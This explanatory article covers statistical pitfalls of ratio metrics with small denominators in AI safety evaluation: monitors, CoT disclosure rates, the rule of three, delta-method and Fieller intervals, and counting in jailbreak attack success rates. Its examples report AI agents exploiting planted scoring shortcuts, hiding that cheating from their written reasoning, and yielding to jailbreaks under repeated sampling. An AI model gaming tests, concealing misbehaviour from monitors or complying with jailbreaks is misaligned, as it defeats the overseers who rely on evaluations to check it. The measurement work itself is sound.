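# Ratio metrics with small denominators in AI safety evaluation

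## What conditional rates measure and where their denominators come from

AI safety evaluations report many results as conditional rates, such as the share of attacks that succeed, of harmful prompts that a model refuses, of alarms that prove correct, or of cheating runs in which the model's written reasoning discloses the cheating. A conditional rate's denominator is the number of eligible cases, and the rate is the share of them that show some property. When very few cases are eligible, often because a model has improved or the behaviour was rare to begin with, the rate is noisy, may be biased or undefined, and can move in the opposite direction to the harm evaluators care about.

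In a made-up example, an older model cheats in 60 of 2,000 test runs and discloses the cheating in its reasoning in 30 of them, a disclosure rate of 50%. A newer model cheats in 4 of 2,000 runs and discloses it in 1, a rate of 25%. Undisclosed cheating fell from 30 runs to 3, but the disclosure rate halved, which makes the newer model look worse.

The two results are consistent because the base rate, which is how often the behaviour occurs in the population measured, fell from 3% in the older model to 0.2% in the newer one. Multiplying the base rate by a conditional rate gives a joint rate, which is the share of all cases that are both eligible and show the property. Its denominator is fixed in advance. For undisclosed cheating, the joint rate is 3% × 50% = 1.5% in the older model and 0.2% × 75% = 0.15% in the newer one. It fell tenfold because cheating became fifteen times rarer, even though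 the rate of concealment among cheating runs rose by half.

The disclosure rate is still useful to an overseer who plans to catch cheating by reading a model's reasoning, because it measures how often cheating shows up there when it happens. The base rate of cheating in a test also depends on which tasks the testers chose, so it could be far above 0.2% in a deployment with more temptation to cheat. But the newer model's 25% disclosure rate is based on only four runs, so an uncertainty interval around it covers most of the range from 0 to 100%. Those four runs may also not be the same kind of event as the older model's sixty.

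*Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) provides some evidence for that last worry. It grouped models by how often they exploited a flaw in their scoring, and measured how often a monitor (a system that reads a model's actions or reasoning and flags suspected misbehaviour) caught the exploit. Models that rarely exploited the flaw also put the exploit into words less often. The paper describes this as expected, because such models may never have discovered the strategy and may exploit the flaw only by coincidence. A low disclosure rate in that group therefore does not necessarily mean that the models are concealing anything.

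A real study has the same structure as the made-up example. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) gave seven AI agents small machine-learning tasks, each with a planted shortcut that raises the public test score but fails on hidden data. Two language models served as judges (a judge is the person, rule or model that labels a response), and both labelled 681 runs as cheating. A third model then read the agents' prose in those runs for signs that they knew they were cheating. The number of these runs per agent ranged from 34 for Kimi K2.5 to 132 for Claude Opus 4.6. The third model found no such signs in 16 of Kimi's 34 runs (47%) and 11 of Gemini 3 Flash's 108 (10%), a ratio of more than four to one. Divided by all the runs each agent made, 178 for Kimi and 180 for Gemini, the same counts give 9.0% and 6.1%.

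*BAITBENCH* also includes a clear example of a gate, a filter that decides which cases are eligible. Kimi cheated in 20.8% of all its runs but in 46.8% of its "engaged" runs, those with at least one logged experiment, because 99 of its 178 runs logged none. The same gate changed no other agent's rate by more than five percentage points. It is hard to tell which figure describes Kimi better, because the saved records do not distinguish an agent that made little effort from a response that arrived empty or cut short.

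A study can tighten its definition of misbehaviour and still keep every episode in the denominator. *When Do Language Models Cross the Line?* (2026) compared how often agents used a risky tool when the normal tool had failed permanently and when it would recover after a wait. Risky use was more common under permanent failure in 18 of 21 combinations of model and scenario, and less common in none. A stricter count included a risky call under permanent failure only if the agent had already received an explicit failure message from the normal tool. By that count, risky use was more common under permanent failure in 14 combinations and less common in 3. The denominator still included every episode, so the change came entirely from the numerator. Dividing only by episodes with a failure message would have excluded those in which the agent never tried the normal tool. For one model in the cybersecurity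 scenario, these made up 80 of the 84 episodes with risky use.

### Three rates from one table

One set of cases gives several conditional rates for a monitor or classifier. Suppose, again hypothetically, that a monitor reads the newer model's 2,000 runs, catches three of the four cheating runs and wrongly flags 20 harmless ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating runs | 3 true positives | 1 false negative | 4 |
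| Harmless runs | 20 false positives | 1,976 true negatives | 1,996 |
| Total | 23 | 1,977 | 2,000 |

The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of real cases that the monitor flags, here 3 of 4, or 75%. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless cases that it flags, here 20 of 1,996, or 1%. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are real, here 3 of 23, or 13%. TPR and FPR are each calculated from a single row of the table. Precision is calculated from a column, which includes both real and harmless cases, so it depends on the base rate as well as on the monitor. With the same TPR and FPR on the older model, which cheats in 60 runs, precision would be about 70%.

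The denominators also differ in whether they can be zero. *Algorithmic Accountability in Small Data* (Briscoe, Kepler and colleagues, 2025) separates metrics that divide by the total number of cases, such as accuracy, from metrics that divide one cell of the table by the sum of two cells, such as TPR, FPR and precision. Metrics of the first type always have a value, but each metric of the second type is undefined in n + 1 of the possible tables for n cases. TPR, for example, is undefined when none of the cases is an actual positive. For ten cases, that is 11 of the 286 possible tables, but the tables are not equally likely, and rare behaviour makes the undefined ones likely. At a base rate of 0.2%, a test of 100 independent runs contains no cheating about 82% of the time.

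### Where the denominator comes from

Denominators in safety evaluation come from three sources. The denominator can be a count that the designer fixes before the test begins, which stays above zero. It can be a count that depends on the model's behaviour, which may be zero. Or it can be an estimated difference between two rates, which can be zero or negative.

Benchmarks mostly use denominators fixed by the designer. The main evaluations in *The Tokens Strike Back* (2026) used 600 prompts with three random seeds each, so the share of unsafe outputs had a denominator of 1,800 regardless of what the model did. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the paper used 100 prompts and three seeds to compute an attack success rate (ASR), the share of attacks or attack goals judged to have produced the unwanted behaviour. Each metric had its own population, and over-refusal, for example, covered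 only safe prompts. The model can still have a small influence on the denominator, because the paper divides by the number of valid observations where counts differ.

In deployment, there may be no designer to set the denominator. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) discusses crash reports for automated cars, where a company whose cars drive more miles has more opportunities to crash. Crash counts without mileage therefore depend on both the system's behaviour and the size of the fleet. In the disclosure example, the fall from 30 undisclosed runs to 3 is informative only because each model made 2,000 runs.

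When a rate is calculated only over cases in which a model cheats, refuses or triggers an alarm, the model's behaviour determines the denominator, which can be zero. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall et al., 2026) compares two Google DeepMind models on tests of monitorability, roughly how well a monitor can infer facts about a model's behaviour from what the model writes. DiffusionGemma never misbehaved on one dataset, so there was nothing for a monitor to detect, and the comparison excludes that dataset.

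Researchers handle empty groups in different ways, and the choice affects the published average. *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (2026) omitted models with an empty group from its conditional averages rather than scoring them as zero. It calculated joint percentages separately, over all eligible pairs of observations. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2026) used a default value for one component of its score, the true-negative rate, which is the share of negative cases that the monitor leaves unflagged. When there were no negative cases, it set this rate to 1, the best possible value, so that the rest of the score would determine the result. Omitting models changes which models the average describes, while a default value keeps every model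 in the average but includes a number that nobody measured.

A denominator can also be computed from an estimated difference, as in the work of Lewis-Lim and colleagues. They added a cue to medical questions, such as a sentence claiming that most colleagues favour a particular wrong option. The total effect (TE) of the cue is the rate of the cued answer with the cue minus the rate without it. For Qwen3-4B, the colleague sentence had a TE of 0.21. Some cued answers would have occurred anyway, and nobody can tell which, so they divide TE by the rate of cued answers with the cue to get the minimum share that the cue caused. They then divide the monitor's flagging rate by that share. If, say, the model gave the cued answer 42% of the time with the cue and 21% without, the cue would account for at least half of the cued answers, and a monitor that flagged a quarter of them would score 0.25 / 0.5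 = 0.5.

TE is the difference between two rates, so it can be negative. This can happen because the cue pushes the model away from the suggested option, but more often the cue has little effect and sampling noise makes the estimate negative. Noise can do this even when the true quantity cannot be negative. For example, *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) estimates the average squared gap between two probabilities with an unbiased estimator that is sometimes negative. A negative TE makes the monitor's score meaningless, and a tiny one makes it very unstable, because the variance of a ratio grows as its denominator approaches zero.

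Papers usually handle small denominators by excluding questions or datasets that fall below a threshold. Lewis-Lim and colleagues and *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) both score only questions with an estimated TE above zero. In one of Lewis-Lim and colleagues' settings, no question passed, so that model received no score. Engels and colleagues dropped five datasets because at least one of their two models did not respond enough to the intervention.

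### Standard error, confidence interval and the rule of three

The standard error of an estimate is how much it would typically vary if someone repeated the study with fresh samples. For a proportion p among n independent cases, it is √(p(1 − p)/n). In an example from Briscoe and colleagues, with 100 cases and a true rate of 75%, the standard error is 4.3 percentage points. For a conditional rate, n is the number of eligible cases, so the newer model's disclosure rate has an n of 4 even though the test had 2,000 runs.

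A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true value at least about 95% of the time over many repeated studies. Kaur (2026) calculated one in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* for a result in the model card of Anthropic's Claude 2, where 4 of 328 test prompts produced a response judged more harmful than a fixed refusal. The observed rate is 1.2%, and the exact interval runs from 0.33% to 3.09%.

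When no events are observed, the standard-error formula gives zero, which would imply perfect certainty, so the rule of three is used instead. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no events in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives an upper 95% bound close to 3/n. Kaur applied the bound to AdvBench, a benchmark of 520 harmful prompts, where a result with no harmful responses is still consistent with a harm rate of up to 0.57%.

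Drug safety has used the rule for decades. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* traces its first discussion in the medical literature to 1975 and notes that it also works for subgroups, where n is the size of the subgroup and the bound is therefore higher. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the rule for samples above 30, but only after checking how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm. The same concern applies to an AI judge that misses harmful responses, because zero detections limit only the rate of harm that the judge can recognise. A published "0%" may not mean zero events, since two failures in 520 prompts also give 0% when rounded to the nearest whole percent. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) points out that the count remains unknown without a denominator or a rounding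 convention.

### The quantity one wants to know

The estimand is the quantity a study is meant to measure, and the estimate is the number it produces. A confidence interval describes sampling error around the estimate but does not show whether the study chose the right estimand. In the disclosure example, the probability that a cheating run admits its cheating is one estimand, and the probability that any given run contains undisclosed cheating is another. *Measuring GEO Visibility* (2026), a paper on how AI search engines mention brands and sources, includes the unit and the denominator in the estimand's definition, a practice that is useful here too.

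Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) apply the distinction to attack success rates (ASRs) in *Comparison requires valid measurement*. They treat an ASR as an estimate of a success probability that depends on a population of harmful goals, a criterion for success and the conditions of the attack. As an analogy, they describe a clinical trial that compares three-year survival under the standard treatment with two-year survival under a new one. Enrolling more patients would narrow both confidence intervals but would not make the comparison valid.

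A single score can also stand for more than one estimand. *New Report*, published in February 2026 by the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from accuracy across all similar questions. The intervals for the latter are larger because the choice of questions adds uncertainty. Huang (2026), in *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?*, describes two coding agents that solved 79.2% and 78.8% of 500 software problems. This ranking applies to that particular mix of problems. Counting each software project equally defines a different estimand, which requires reweighting the same runs.

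The unit of counting matters as much as the population. In the Claude 2 test, Anthropic sampled five responses to each of the 328 prompts, 1,640 in all, but counted the four reported failures by prompt. The failure rate per response is more relevant to claims about deployment because users receive responses, but Kaur found that it cannot be calculated from the published figures.

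## Theory: how a ratio behaves as its denominator shrinks

A second test of 2,000 runs on the newer model might contain two or seven cheating runs instead of four. The denominator of the model's disclosure rate is therefore random, which makes the rate random too.

Let n be the number of independent samples, π the eligibility rate (the chance that a sample is eligible) and θ the conditional rate. The number of eligible cases, m, follows a binomial distribution with n trials and probability π. Given m, the number of those cases with the property, k, follows a binomial distribution with m trials and probability θ. Briscoe and colleagues prove this two-stage form for the true-positive rate, the false-positive rate, precision and similar metrics. The estimate of θ is k/m.

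For a fixed m, the variance of k/m is θ(1 − θ)/m. When nπ is large, m stays close to its mean of nπ, which gives

Var(k/m) ≈ θ(1 − θ)/(nπ).

With 1,000 samples and an eligibility rate of 1%, about 10 cases are eligible. At θ = 0.5 the standard error is √(0.25/10), or about 16 percentage points. The exact figure is nearer 17, because the number of eligible cases varies between repetitions, and a shortfall below 10 raises the variance more than an equal excess lowers it.

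A 95% margin of 5 points at θ = 0.5 requires 1.96 × √(0.25/m) = 0.05, so m must be about 385, and a test needs about 38,500 samples to find that many. The worst case is θ = 0.5, and at θ = 0.9 about 13,900 samples are enough. The number of samples needed is proportional to 1/π. If a new model misbehaves a tenth as often as the old one, measuring its disclosure rate with the same precision takes ten times as many samples.

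In the same example, the joint rate, πθ, has a standard error of 0.22 percentage points, and this error shrinks as the behaviour becomes rarer. But the joint rate is only 0.5%, so the error is 45% of the rate. Switching to a joint rate therefore keeps the result defined but does not make a comparison between two rare behaviours precise.

The formula also assumes that eligible cases are independent, which often fails when a few prompts produce most of the rare behaviour. *Applying the Delta Method in Metric Analytics* (Deng, Knoblich and Lu, 2018), a guide based on online experiments at Microsoft, gives the correction for clusters of equal size. With c cases in each cluster, the variance is multiplied by 1 + (c − 1)ρ, where ρ is the share of the total variance that lies between clusters. If the ten eligible cases are five responses to each of two prompts and ρ is 0.5, the variance triples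 and the standard error rises from 16 to 27 percentage points.

### Undefined values and jumps

At an eligibility rate of 0.1%, a test of 1,000 samples contains one eligible case on average. The chance that it contains none is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, in which case the metric is undefined. The chance that it contains exactly one is also about 37%, in which case the metric must be either 0% or 100%.

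In *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (Xiao, 2026), one model passed on a planted instruction in none of 72 trials. For that model, the recall (TPR) of the filter under test had a denominator of zero and was therefore undefined. The filter's false-positive rate on legitimate replies could still be measured, and it was 51%.

Briscoe and colleagues count n + 1 tables for which TPR is undefined. These are the tables with no actual positives, so all n cases are either false positives or true negatives, and the number of false positives can be anything from 0 to n. The same argument applies to FPR and precision.

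Whether a score is undefined can depend on how a programmer writes the formula. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Its original form divides by both, so it is undefined in every table without true positives, which is 66 of the 286 possible tables for ten cases. The simplified form, 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN), where TP, FP and FN count true positives, false positives and false negatives, is undefined in only one. For the same failed detector, one program may therefore return an error and another a score of zero.

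Small denominators also make a metric move in large steps. With four eligible cases, a rate can only be 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%, and with five it moves in steps of 20 points. If a developer requires a disclosure rate of at least 50% and the model's true rate is exactly 50%, the model has a 69% chance of passing with four cheating runs, 50% with five and 66% with six. Briscoe and colleagues call this pattern jaggedness and propose a significance test and a smoothing method to deal with it.

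Their experiments also show how a default value can distort an error estimate. They drew small subsamples from real datasets and, for the unsmoothed baseline, added 10⁻¹⁰ to each cell of the table to avoid dividing by zero. This turns an undefined TPR into 0.5. The error of TPR then rose as the subsamples grew from one case to about eight, whereas it fell steadily without the added constant.

### Ratios with an estimated denominator

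A ratio is harder to handle when its denominator is an estimated effect. Suppose a cue raises the rate of some behaviour by B = 0.10, and in separate runs it raises the rate at which a monitor flags the model by A = 0.05. The ratio A/B is 0.5, or one extra flag for every two extra instances of the behaviour. A and B are each the difference between two measured rates, and both contain sampling error.

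The delta method approximates the variance of such a ratio by replacing the curved function A/B with a straight line near the true values a and b:

A/B − a/b ≈ (A − a)/b − (a/b²)(B − b).

Writing R for a/b, σ_A² and σ_B² for the variances of A and B, and σ_AB for their covariance, the variance of the right-hand side is

Var(A/B) ≈ (σ_A² − 2Rσ_AB + R²σ_B²)/b².

The variance has b² in its denominator, so it grows quickly as the effect shrinks. If A has a standard error of 0.02 and B one of 0.04, the standard error of the ratio is about 0.28. Some researchers divide by B as if it were known exactly, which would give 0.20 here. Franz (2007) calls this the zero-variance method and advises against it in *Ratios*, a guide for psychologists.

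For k/m, the delta method again gives θ(1 − θ)/(nπ). As the denominator shrinks, the required sample size grows faster when the denominator is an effect than when it is a count of eligible cases. If the behaviour occurs in 45% of runs with the cue and 35% without it, estimating B with a standard error of 0.04 takes about 300 runs in each condition. An effect one fifth as large needs about 25 times as many runs to be equally distinguishable from zero, whereas a conditional rate with one fifth as many eligible cases needs only five times as many samples for the same precision.

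Missing labels can also turn an ordinary count into an estimate. In *Model Evaluation in the Dark*, Dervovic and Cashmore (2025) fill in each missing label with a random draw from its estimated probability and recalculate the metric many times. The denominator of TPR is the number of real cases, which depends on the labels and so changes from draw to draw, while the denominator of precision is the number of flagged cases, which stays fixed.

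### When a ratio is biased

The average of a ratio, E[A/B], generally differs from the ratio of the averages, E[A]/E[B]. The reason is that 1/B is a curve. When B is positive, an underestimate raises 1/B by more than an equally large overestimate lowers it. To second order, the bias is

E[A/B] − a/b ≈ aσ_B²/b³ − σ_AB/b².

In the example with a standard error of 0.04 for B, the bias is about 0.08, so the ratio averages roughly 0.58 instead of 0.50. Deng and colleagues give the same expression as a correction, but their algorithm adds it to the estimate, even though removing the bias requires subtracting it.

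Even this approximation fails when the denominator is very close to zero. *A Geometric Approach to Confidence Sets for Ratios* (von Luxburg and Franz, 2007) points out that if B follows a normal distribution, the average of A/B does not exist, because B has some chance of landing arbitrarily close to zero and those values contribute too much to the average. In the extreme case, A and B are independent normal estimates that both have a true value of zero, and A/B follows a Cauchy distribution. The mean of a thousand independent Cauchy values is exactly as spread out as a single one, so averaging a ratio score over many datasets with no real effect does not make it more reliable.

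A conditional rate does not have this bias because k counts a subset of the cases in m. For any given m, the expected value of k is mθ, so the expected value of k/m is θ whenever m is above zero. In the bias formula, the covariance of k and m is θ times the variance of m, so the two terms cancel. This holds as long as θ does not depend on the number of eligible cases and the analyst excludes repetitions where m is zero, which leave the rate undefined. At θ = 0.5 and one expected eligible case, scoring those repetitions as 0 would lower the average to 0.32, and scoring them as 1 would raise it to 0.68.

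A metric can look like a conditional rate even if the cases in its numerator are not a subset of those in its denominator. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), a Chinese safety benchmark, includes a "risk leakage index" whose numerator may count records with disputed labels, while its denominator excludes them. The paper notes that the index can exceed 100% and should not be read as a probability. A ratio whose denominator is an estimated difference also lacks the subset structure, because no identifiable group of cases corresponds to the difference. Its numerator and denominator may be correlated, but the two bias terms do not necessarily cancel.

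### Fieller's interval

The statistician E. C. Fieller found a way to build a confidence set for a ratio without relying on the distribution of A/B. Take any candidate value r for the true ratio. If r is correct, then a − rb = 0, so the quantity A − rB has a mean of zero. If A and B are normal, A − rB is normal too, with variance σ_A² − 2rσ_AB + r²σ_B². Fieller's set contains every r for which A − rB is within 1.96 standard errors of zero. With z = 1.96 and independent A and B, squaring and rearranging gives

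(B² − z²σ_B²)r² − 2ABr + (A² − z²σ_A²) ≤ 0.

The sign of the first coefficient determines the shape of the set. If B differs significantly from zero, meaning it is more than 1.96 standard errors away, the coefficient is positive, the parabola opens upwards and the solutions form a bounded interval between its two roots. If B is closer to zero than that, the coefficient is negative, the parabola opens downwards and the solutions extend to infinity in both directions.

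The table keeps A at 0.05 with a standard error of 0.02 and B at 0.10, and changes only the standard error of B.

| Standard error of B | B divided by its standard error | Delta-method interval | Fieller's set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 2.5 | −0.05 to 1.05 | 0.10 to 2.49 |
| 0.05 | 2.0 | −0.13 to 1.13 | 0.10 to 25.2 |
| 0.06 | 1.7 | −0.21 to 1.21 | everything except −2.70 to 0.09 |

The delta-method interval widens only a little from row to row, while Fieller's upper limit rises tenfold and then disappears. It disappears because, at a standard error of 0.06, the data are compatible with effects just above zero, which make the ratio huge and positive, and effects just below zero, which make it huge and negative. If the standard error of A were also 0.06, Fieller's confidence set would contain every number.

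Von Luxburg and Franz explain the three shapes with a picture. They plot the estimates as a point, with B on the horizontal axis and A on the vertical, so the ratio is the slope of the line from the origin to that point. An ellipse around the point represents the uncertainty, and the slopes of the two lines from the origin that just touch it are the limits of Fieller's set. If the ellipse crosses the vertical axis, some of the lines between those two are vertical or nearly so, and their slopes are unbounded. If the ellipse contains the origin, no slope can be ruled out.

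They also justify a simpler method that does not require A and B to be jointly normal. This method calculates a 97.5% interval for each and takes every ratio of a value in A's interval to a value in B's. The resulting range covers the true ratio at least 95% of the time. It is wider than Fieller's interval, running from about 0.03 to 9.2 in the first row of the table, and it also becomes unbounded when the interval for B includes zero.

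Franz gives an example from a published experiment in which the denominator was barely significantly different from zero. Fieller's method gave an upper limit of 498, while every other method Franz applied gave one below 10. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a paper on improving chat models in production, uses Fieller's method to compare average user engagement in a test group and a control group. The paper's formula gives an ordinary interval only if the control group's average is significantly different from zero.

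### Why an interval that is always finite fails

No better method can eliminate infinite intervals for a class of problems that includes ratios of regression coefficients. Gleser and Hwang (1987), in *The Nonexistence of 100(1-α)% Confidence Sets of Finite Expected Diameter*, proved that no confidence interval for these problems has both a finite expected length and a confidence level above zero. The confidence level here is the lowest coverage over all the true values that the model allows.

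The argument is easiest to follow for A/B. Suppose that the true denominator is a tiny number ε and the true numerator is rε, so the true ratio is r. Whether r is 1 or 1,000,000, if ε is small enough, the data look almost exactly as they would if both true values were zero, so no sample of the given size can distinguish the two ratios. A valid 95% method must therefore produce intervals that include 1 in about 95% of such samples, and the same holds for 1,000,000 or any other number. An interval that is always finite cannot do this, because the chance that it reaches r falls to zero as r grows. Its coverage gets arbitrarily close to zero when the ratio is large enough and the denominator is small enough.

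*Some Impossibility Theorems in Econometrics with Applications to Structural and Dynamic Models* (Dufour, 1997) extended the result and applied it to the ratio of two regression coefficients. When both coefficients are zero, a valid 95% confidence set must be unbounded at least 95% of the time. Delta-method intervals are always bounded, so their true confidence level is zero, whatever level the analyst intended. Ruling out a denominator of exactly zero does not help, because the denominator can still be arbitrarily close to zero. *Impossible Inference in Econometrics* (2016) generalised the conditions under which bounded confidence sets are impossible.

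The bootstrap estimates uncertainty by resampling the data and recalculating the ratio each time. Its standard versions have the same problem, because they also give finite limits. Franz describes a variant that avoids the problem by resampling the standardised A − rB and then solving Fieller's inequality.

Dufour's theorem also covers quantities with a limited range, such as rates between 0 and 1. If the data contain no information about the rate, a valid 95% confidence set must span the whole range at least 90% of the time. A conditional rate with no eligible cases is one example, so its interval should be 0 to 100%. Forcing an unstable ratio into the range from 0 to 1 does not supply the missing information. An exact binomial interval based on m, with 0 to 100% reported when m is zero, keeps its coverage however rare the behaviour is.

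A larger sample narrows the range of denominators around zero where the delta method's coverage is poor, but doesn't eliminate it. Hwang and Liu (1992), in *Existence and nonexistence theorems of finite diameter sequential confidence regions*, state that in errors-in-variables models, where the explanatory variables are measured with error, finite confidence sets have a minimum coverage of zero at any fixed sample size. For any particular nonzero denominator, enough data will bring the delta method close to its intended coverage, but the amount needed depends on the true denominator, which is unknown.

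These are worst-case results, and simulations show how coverage changes with the denominator's distance from zero. A blog post, *You can't construct confidence intervals near a region of non-identifiability* (2022), simulates a true ratio of 10 with a true denominator equal to a tenth of its standard error. The nominal 95% delta-method interval usually contained the true ratio in fewer than 400 of 1,000 runs. In the simulations of Deng and colleagues, the delta method covered the true value at least 93% of the time, even with 20 observations per group. The true denominator in those simulations was always at least about 4.5 standard errors from zero, so this result does not apply to weak effects. Franz recommends the delta method only when the standard error is less than a third of the denominator. For the example's effect of 0.10, that takes about 430 runs in each condition.

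Franz warns that if a ratio is published only when its Fieller interval is bounded, coverage among the published ratios can be arbitrarily low, because the procedure as a whole never reports an unbounded set. Excluding questions or datasets with a small estimated effect raises the same concern. Sample splitting, which uses separate data to choose the cases and to measure them, removes the selection bias, but the theorem still applies to any finite interval for the result.

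### The mean of ratios and the ratio of totals

When a study has several tasks, researchers can average the ratios from each task, or divide the sum of the numerators by the sum of the denominators. In this made-up example, a model cheats on three tasks.

| Task | Cheating runs | Disclosed | Disclosure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 80 | 40 | 50% |
| Second | 18 | 9 | 50% |
| Third | 2 | 2 | 100% |
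| Ratio of totals | 100 | 51 | 51% |
| Mean of the three ratios | | | 67% |

If one of the two cheating runs on the third task had not disclosed the cheating, the ratio of totals would fall by 1 point and the mean of the ratios by 17, both to 50%. If each cheating run had a 50% chance of disclosing the cheating, the standard error would be 5 points for the ratio of totals and 13 points for the mean of the ratios.

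The two figures also estimate different quantities. The ratio of totals gives each cheating run equal weight, while the mean of ratios gives each task equal weight. Deng and colleagues make the same distinction between an average over all observations and a "double average" that weights clusters equally. If the tasks represent distinct situations that matter equally, the mean of ratios may be the right target despite its noise, but it needs enough eligible cases in every task.

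Averaging ratios is much more dangerous when each denominator is an estimated effect. Suppose three questions have effects of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.01 and numerators of 0.25, 0.15 and 0.02. The ratios are 0.5, 0.5 and 2.0. Their mean is 1.0, and the ratio of totals is 0.52. If sampling noise changes the third effect from 0.01 to −0.01, the mean of ratios drops to −0.33 and the ratio of totals rises to 0.53.

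When individual ratios are averaged, adding more pairs of measurements can make the confidence interval less accurate. Franz simulated this approach, which he calls the index method, with 20 and with 500 pairs. The interval was accurate under a smaller range of conditions with 500 pairs, because it narrowed around a biased value. Discarding the most extreme ratios reduced the variability but not the bias. Adding measurements within each pair would help, because it reduces the noise in each denominator relative to its distance from zero.

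All of these results take the eligibility rate, the sample size and the standard error of the denominator as given, so theory cannot show how often these problems occur in real evaluations. Franz investigated this for psychology and neuroscience by placing published studies on a map of his simulation results, and most of them fell in the region where the index method becomes less accurate as the sample grows. A similar map for AI safety would require evaluators to publish their eligible counts and the standard errors of their estimated effects.

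## Benchmark replications and audits: attack success and refusal rates

A jailbreak is a way to get a model to comply with a request it would normally refuse. Most jailbreak benchmarks use a fixed set of prompts, so the denominator is rarely zero. But researchers who reran some of these benchmarks, or read their prompts, found that "attack success rate" can refer to several different ratios. They also found very small denominators when evaluators split the results by category or removed prompts that were not really harmful.

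### Attempts, goals and first refusals

The denominator of an attack success rate (ASR) can be the number of attempts, the number of attack goals, or the number of goals on which a plain request failed. *Security Assessment of DeepSeek Harness with A.I.G* (2026) tested whether instructions hidden in outside content could take over an AI agent, and it uses the number of attempts. One of its judges counted 819 full successes in 14,560 attempts, or 5.6%.

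Jailbreak papers usually calculate attack success rate as a share of goals, although Chouldechova and colleagues point out that the name suggests a share of attacks. A goal is one harmful request from the benchmark, and it typically counts as a success if any of several responses succeeds. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) notes that a goal reached with the first query then counts the same as one reached with the last query allowed, and proposes a score that gives less credit to slower successes.

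The same responses can produce very different percentages under these rules. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) tested seven models on 6,000 prompts, and 3.7% of the responses (1,535 of 41,944) were harmful. At least one model failed on 509 prompts, or 8.5% of the total. All seven failed on 18 prompts, which is 0.3% of the 6,000 but 3.5% of the 509.

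Evaluators can measure what an attack adds by counting only the requests that fail without it. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested eight attack methods on 50 harmful requests. On the model Vicuna-7B, their language-model judge counted 12 of the requests as successes without any attack. An attack called rewriting succeeded on 32 of the 50 (64%). Based on the published totals, its success rate on the 38 requests that failed without an attack could be anywhere from 53% (20 of 38), if the 32 successes include all 12 that needed no attack, to 84% (32 of 38), if they include none of them. Nguyen and colleagues recommend keeping the outcome for each request so that readers can calculate the exact rate.

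This denominator shrinks as a model gets less safe, because a model that answers almost everything leaves few refusals to overturn. On Llama 2 7B, the same judge rated none of the plain requests as successful, so all 50 goals would count. A comparison of the two models by this measure would therefore use a different set of goals for each.

The relationship between the success rate per attempt and the rate per goal depends on how successes are spread across goals. If a goal has a chance p of success on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ. Suppose an attack succeeds in 10% of attempts overall. With 50 attempts on each goal, it will succeed at least once on 99.5% of goals if every goal has the same 10% chance, but on only 10% if it always succeeds on a tenth of the goals and never on the rest.

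The ranking of two attacks can change as the number of attempts grows. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu et al., 2026) gives an example on GPT-4.1-mini, where the attack with the lower success rate on one attempt had the higher rate by 15 attempts. The paper uses a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, to model how the chance of success varies across goals. In this model, the share of goals not yet reached shrinks roughly in proportion to N^(−α), where N is the number of attempts and α is small when many goals have a chance of success close to zero. Using 100 attempts per goal, the paper's method predicted the success rate at 1,000 attempts with an average error below 2 percentage points, compared with 12 for a simpler method.

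### Best of 392 against one attempt

In 2023, Yangsibo Huang and colleagues reported an attack success rate of 0.89 on the Llama 2 13B chat model for their method, Generation Exploitation, and 0.31 for a competing method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient. Chouldechova and colleagues show that the two rates were calculated differently. For each goal, Generation Exploitation sampled 8 responses under each of 49 text-generation settings, and a scoring model chose the best of the 392 responses for the judge to evaluate. Greedy Coordinate Gradient got one response per goal.

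Both rates have the number of goals as their denominator, but 0.89 estimates the chance that at least one of 392 responses to a goal succeeds, while 0.31 estimates the chance that a single response succeeds. A goal with a 1% chance of success per response has a 98% chance of at least one success in 392 responses. If every goal had the same chance, 0.56% per response would produce an ASR of 0.89.

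To find out how much the counting rule mattered, Chouldechova and colleagues reran Generation Exploitation on the original 100 prompts, with 49 responses per prompt at each of the 49 settings. On the 13B model, about 20% of single responses succeeded at all but the most random settings. But the share of prompts with at least one success in 49 responses rose with randomness, because fewer prompts had a practically zero chance of success. On the 7B model, the single-response rate rose more clearly with randomness, so the settings themselves had some effect.

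The replication shows that the gap between 0.89 and 0.31 is not evidence that Generation Exploitation is more effective. The replication doesn't show which method is better, because Chouldechova and colleagues did not rerun the competing method with 392 attempts. They suggest a fairer test would use 392 of the 500 intermediate prompts the competing method generates for each goal.

Chouldechova and colleagues also tested how well an attacker could do by repeating the same question. Chu and colleagues (2024) had compared 17 jailbreak methods on eight models, allowing each method about 50 attempts per goal but the plain prompts only one. For Llama 2 7B, the plain prompts scored 0.31 and the best jailbreak scored 0.88, with a margin of 0.04. When Chouldechova and colleagues sampled 50 responses to each of the same 160 plain prompts at a very random sampling setting, the attack success rate was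 0.83. Most of the other jailbreaks had scored below 0.6 on this model.

The comparison of 0.83 with 0.88 is only approximate because the two teams used different judges. Chouldechova and colleagues also give the model as Llama 2 7B in their main text but mention the 13B version in their appendix. Their result still shows that a single attempt is too weak a baseline for a method that gets 50, and they recommend that anyone proposing a new jailbreak show that it beats repeated sampling.

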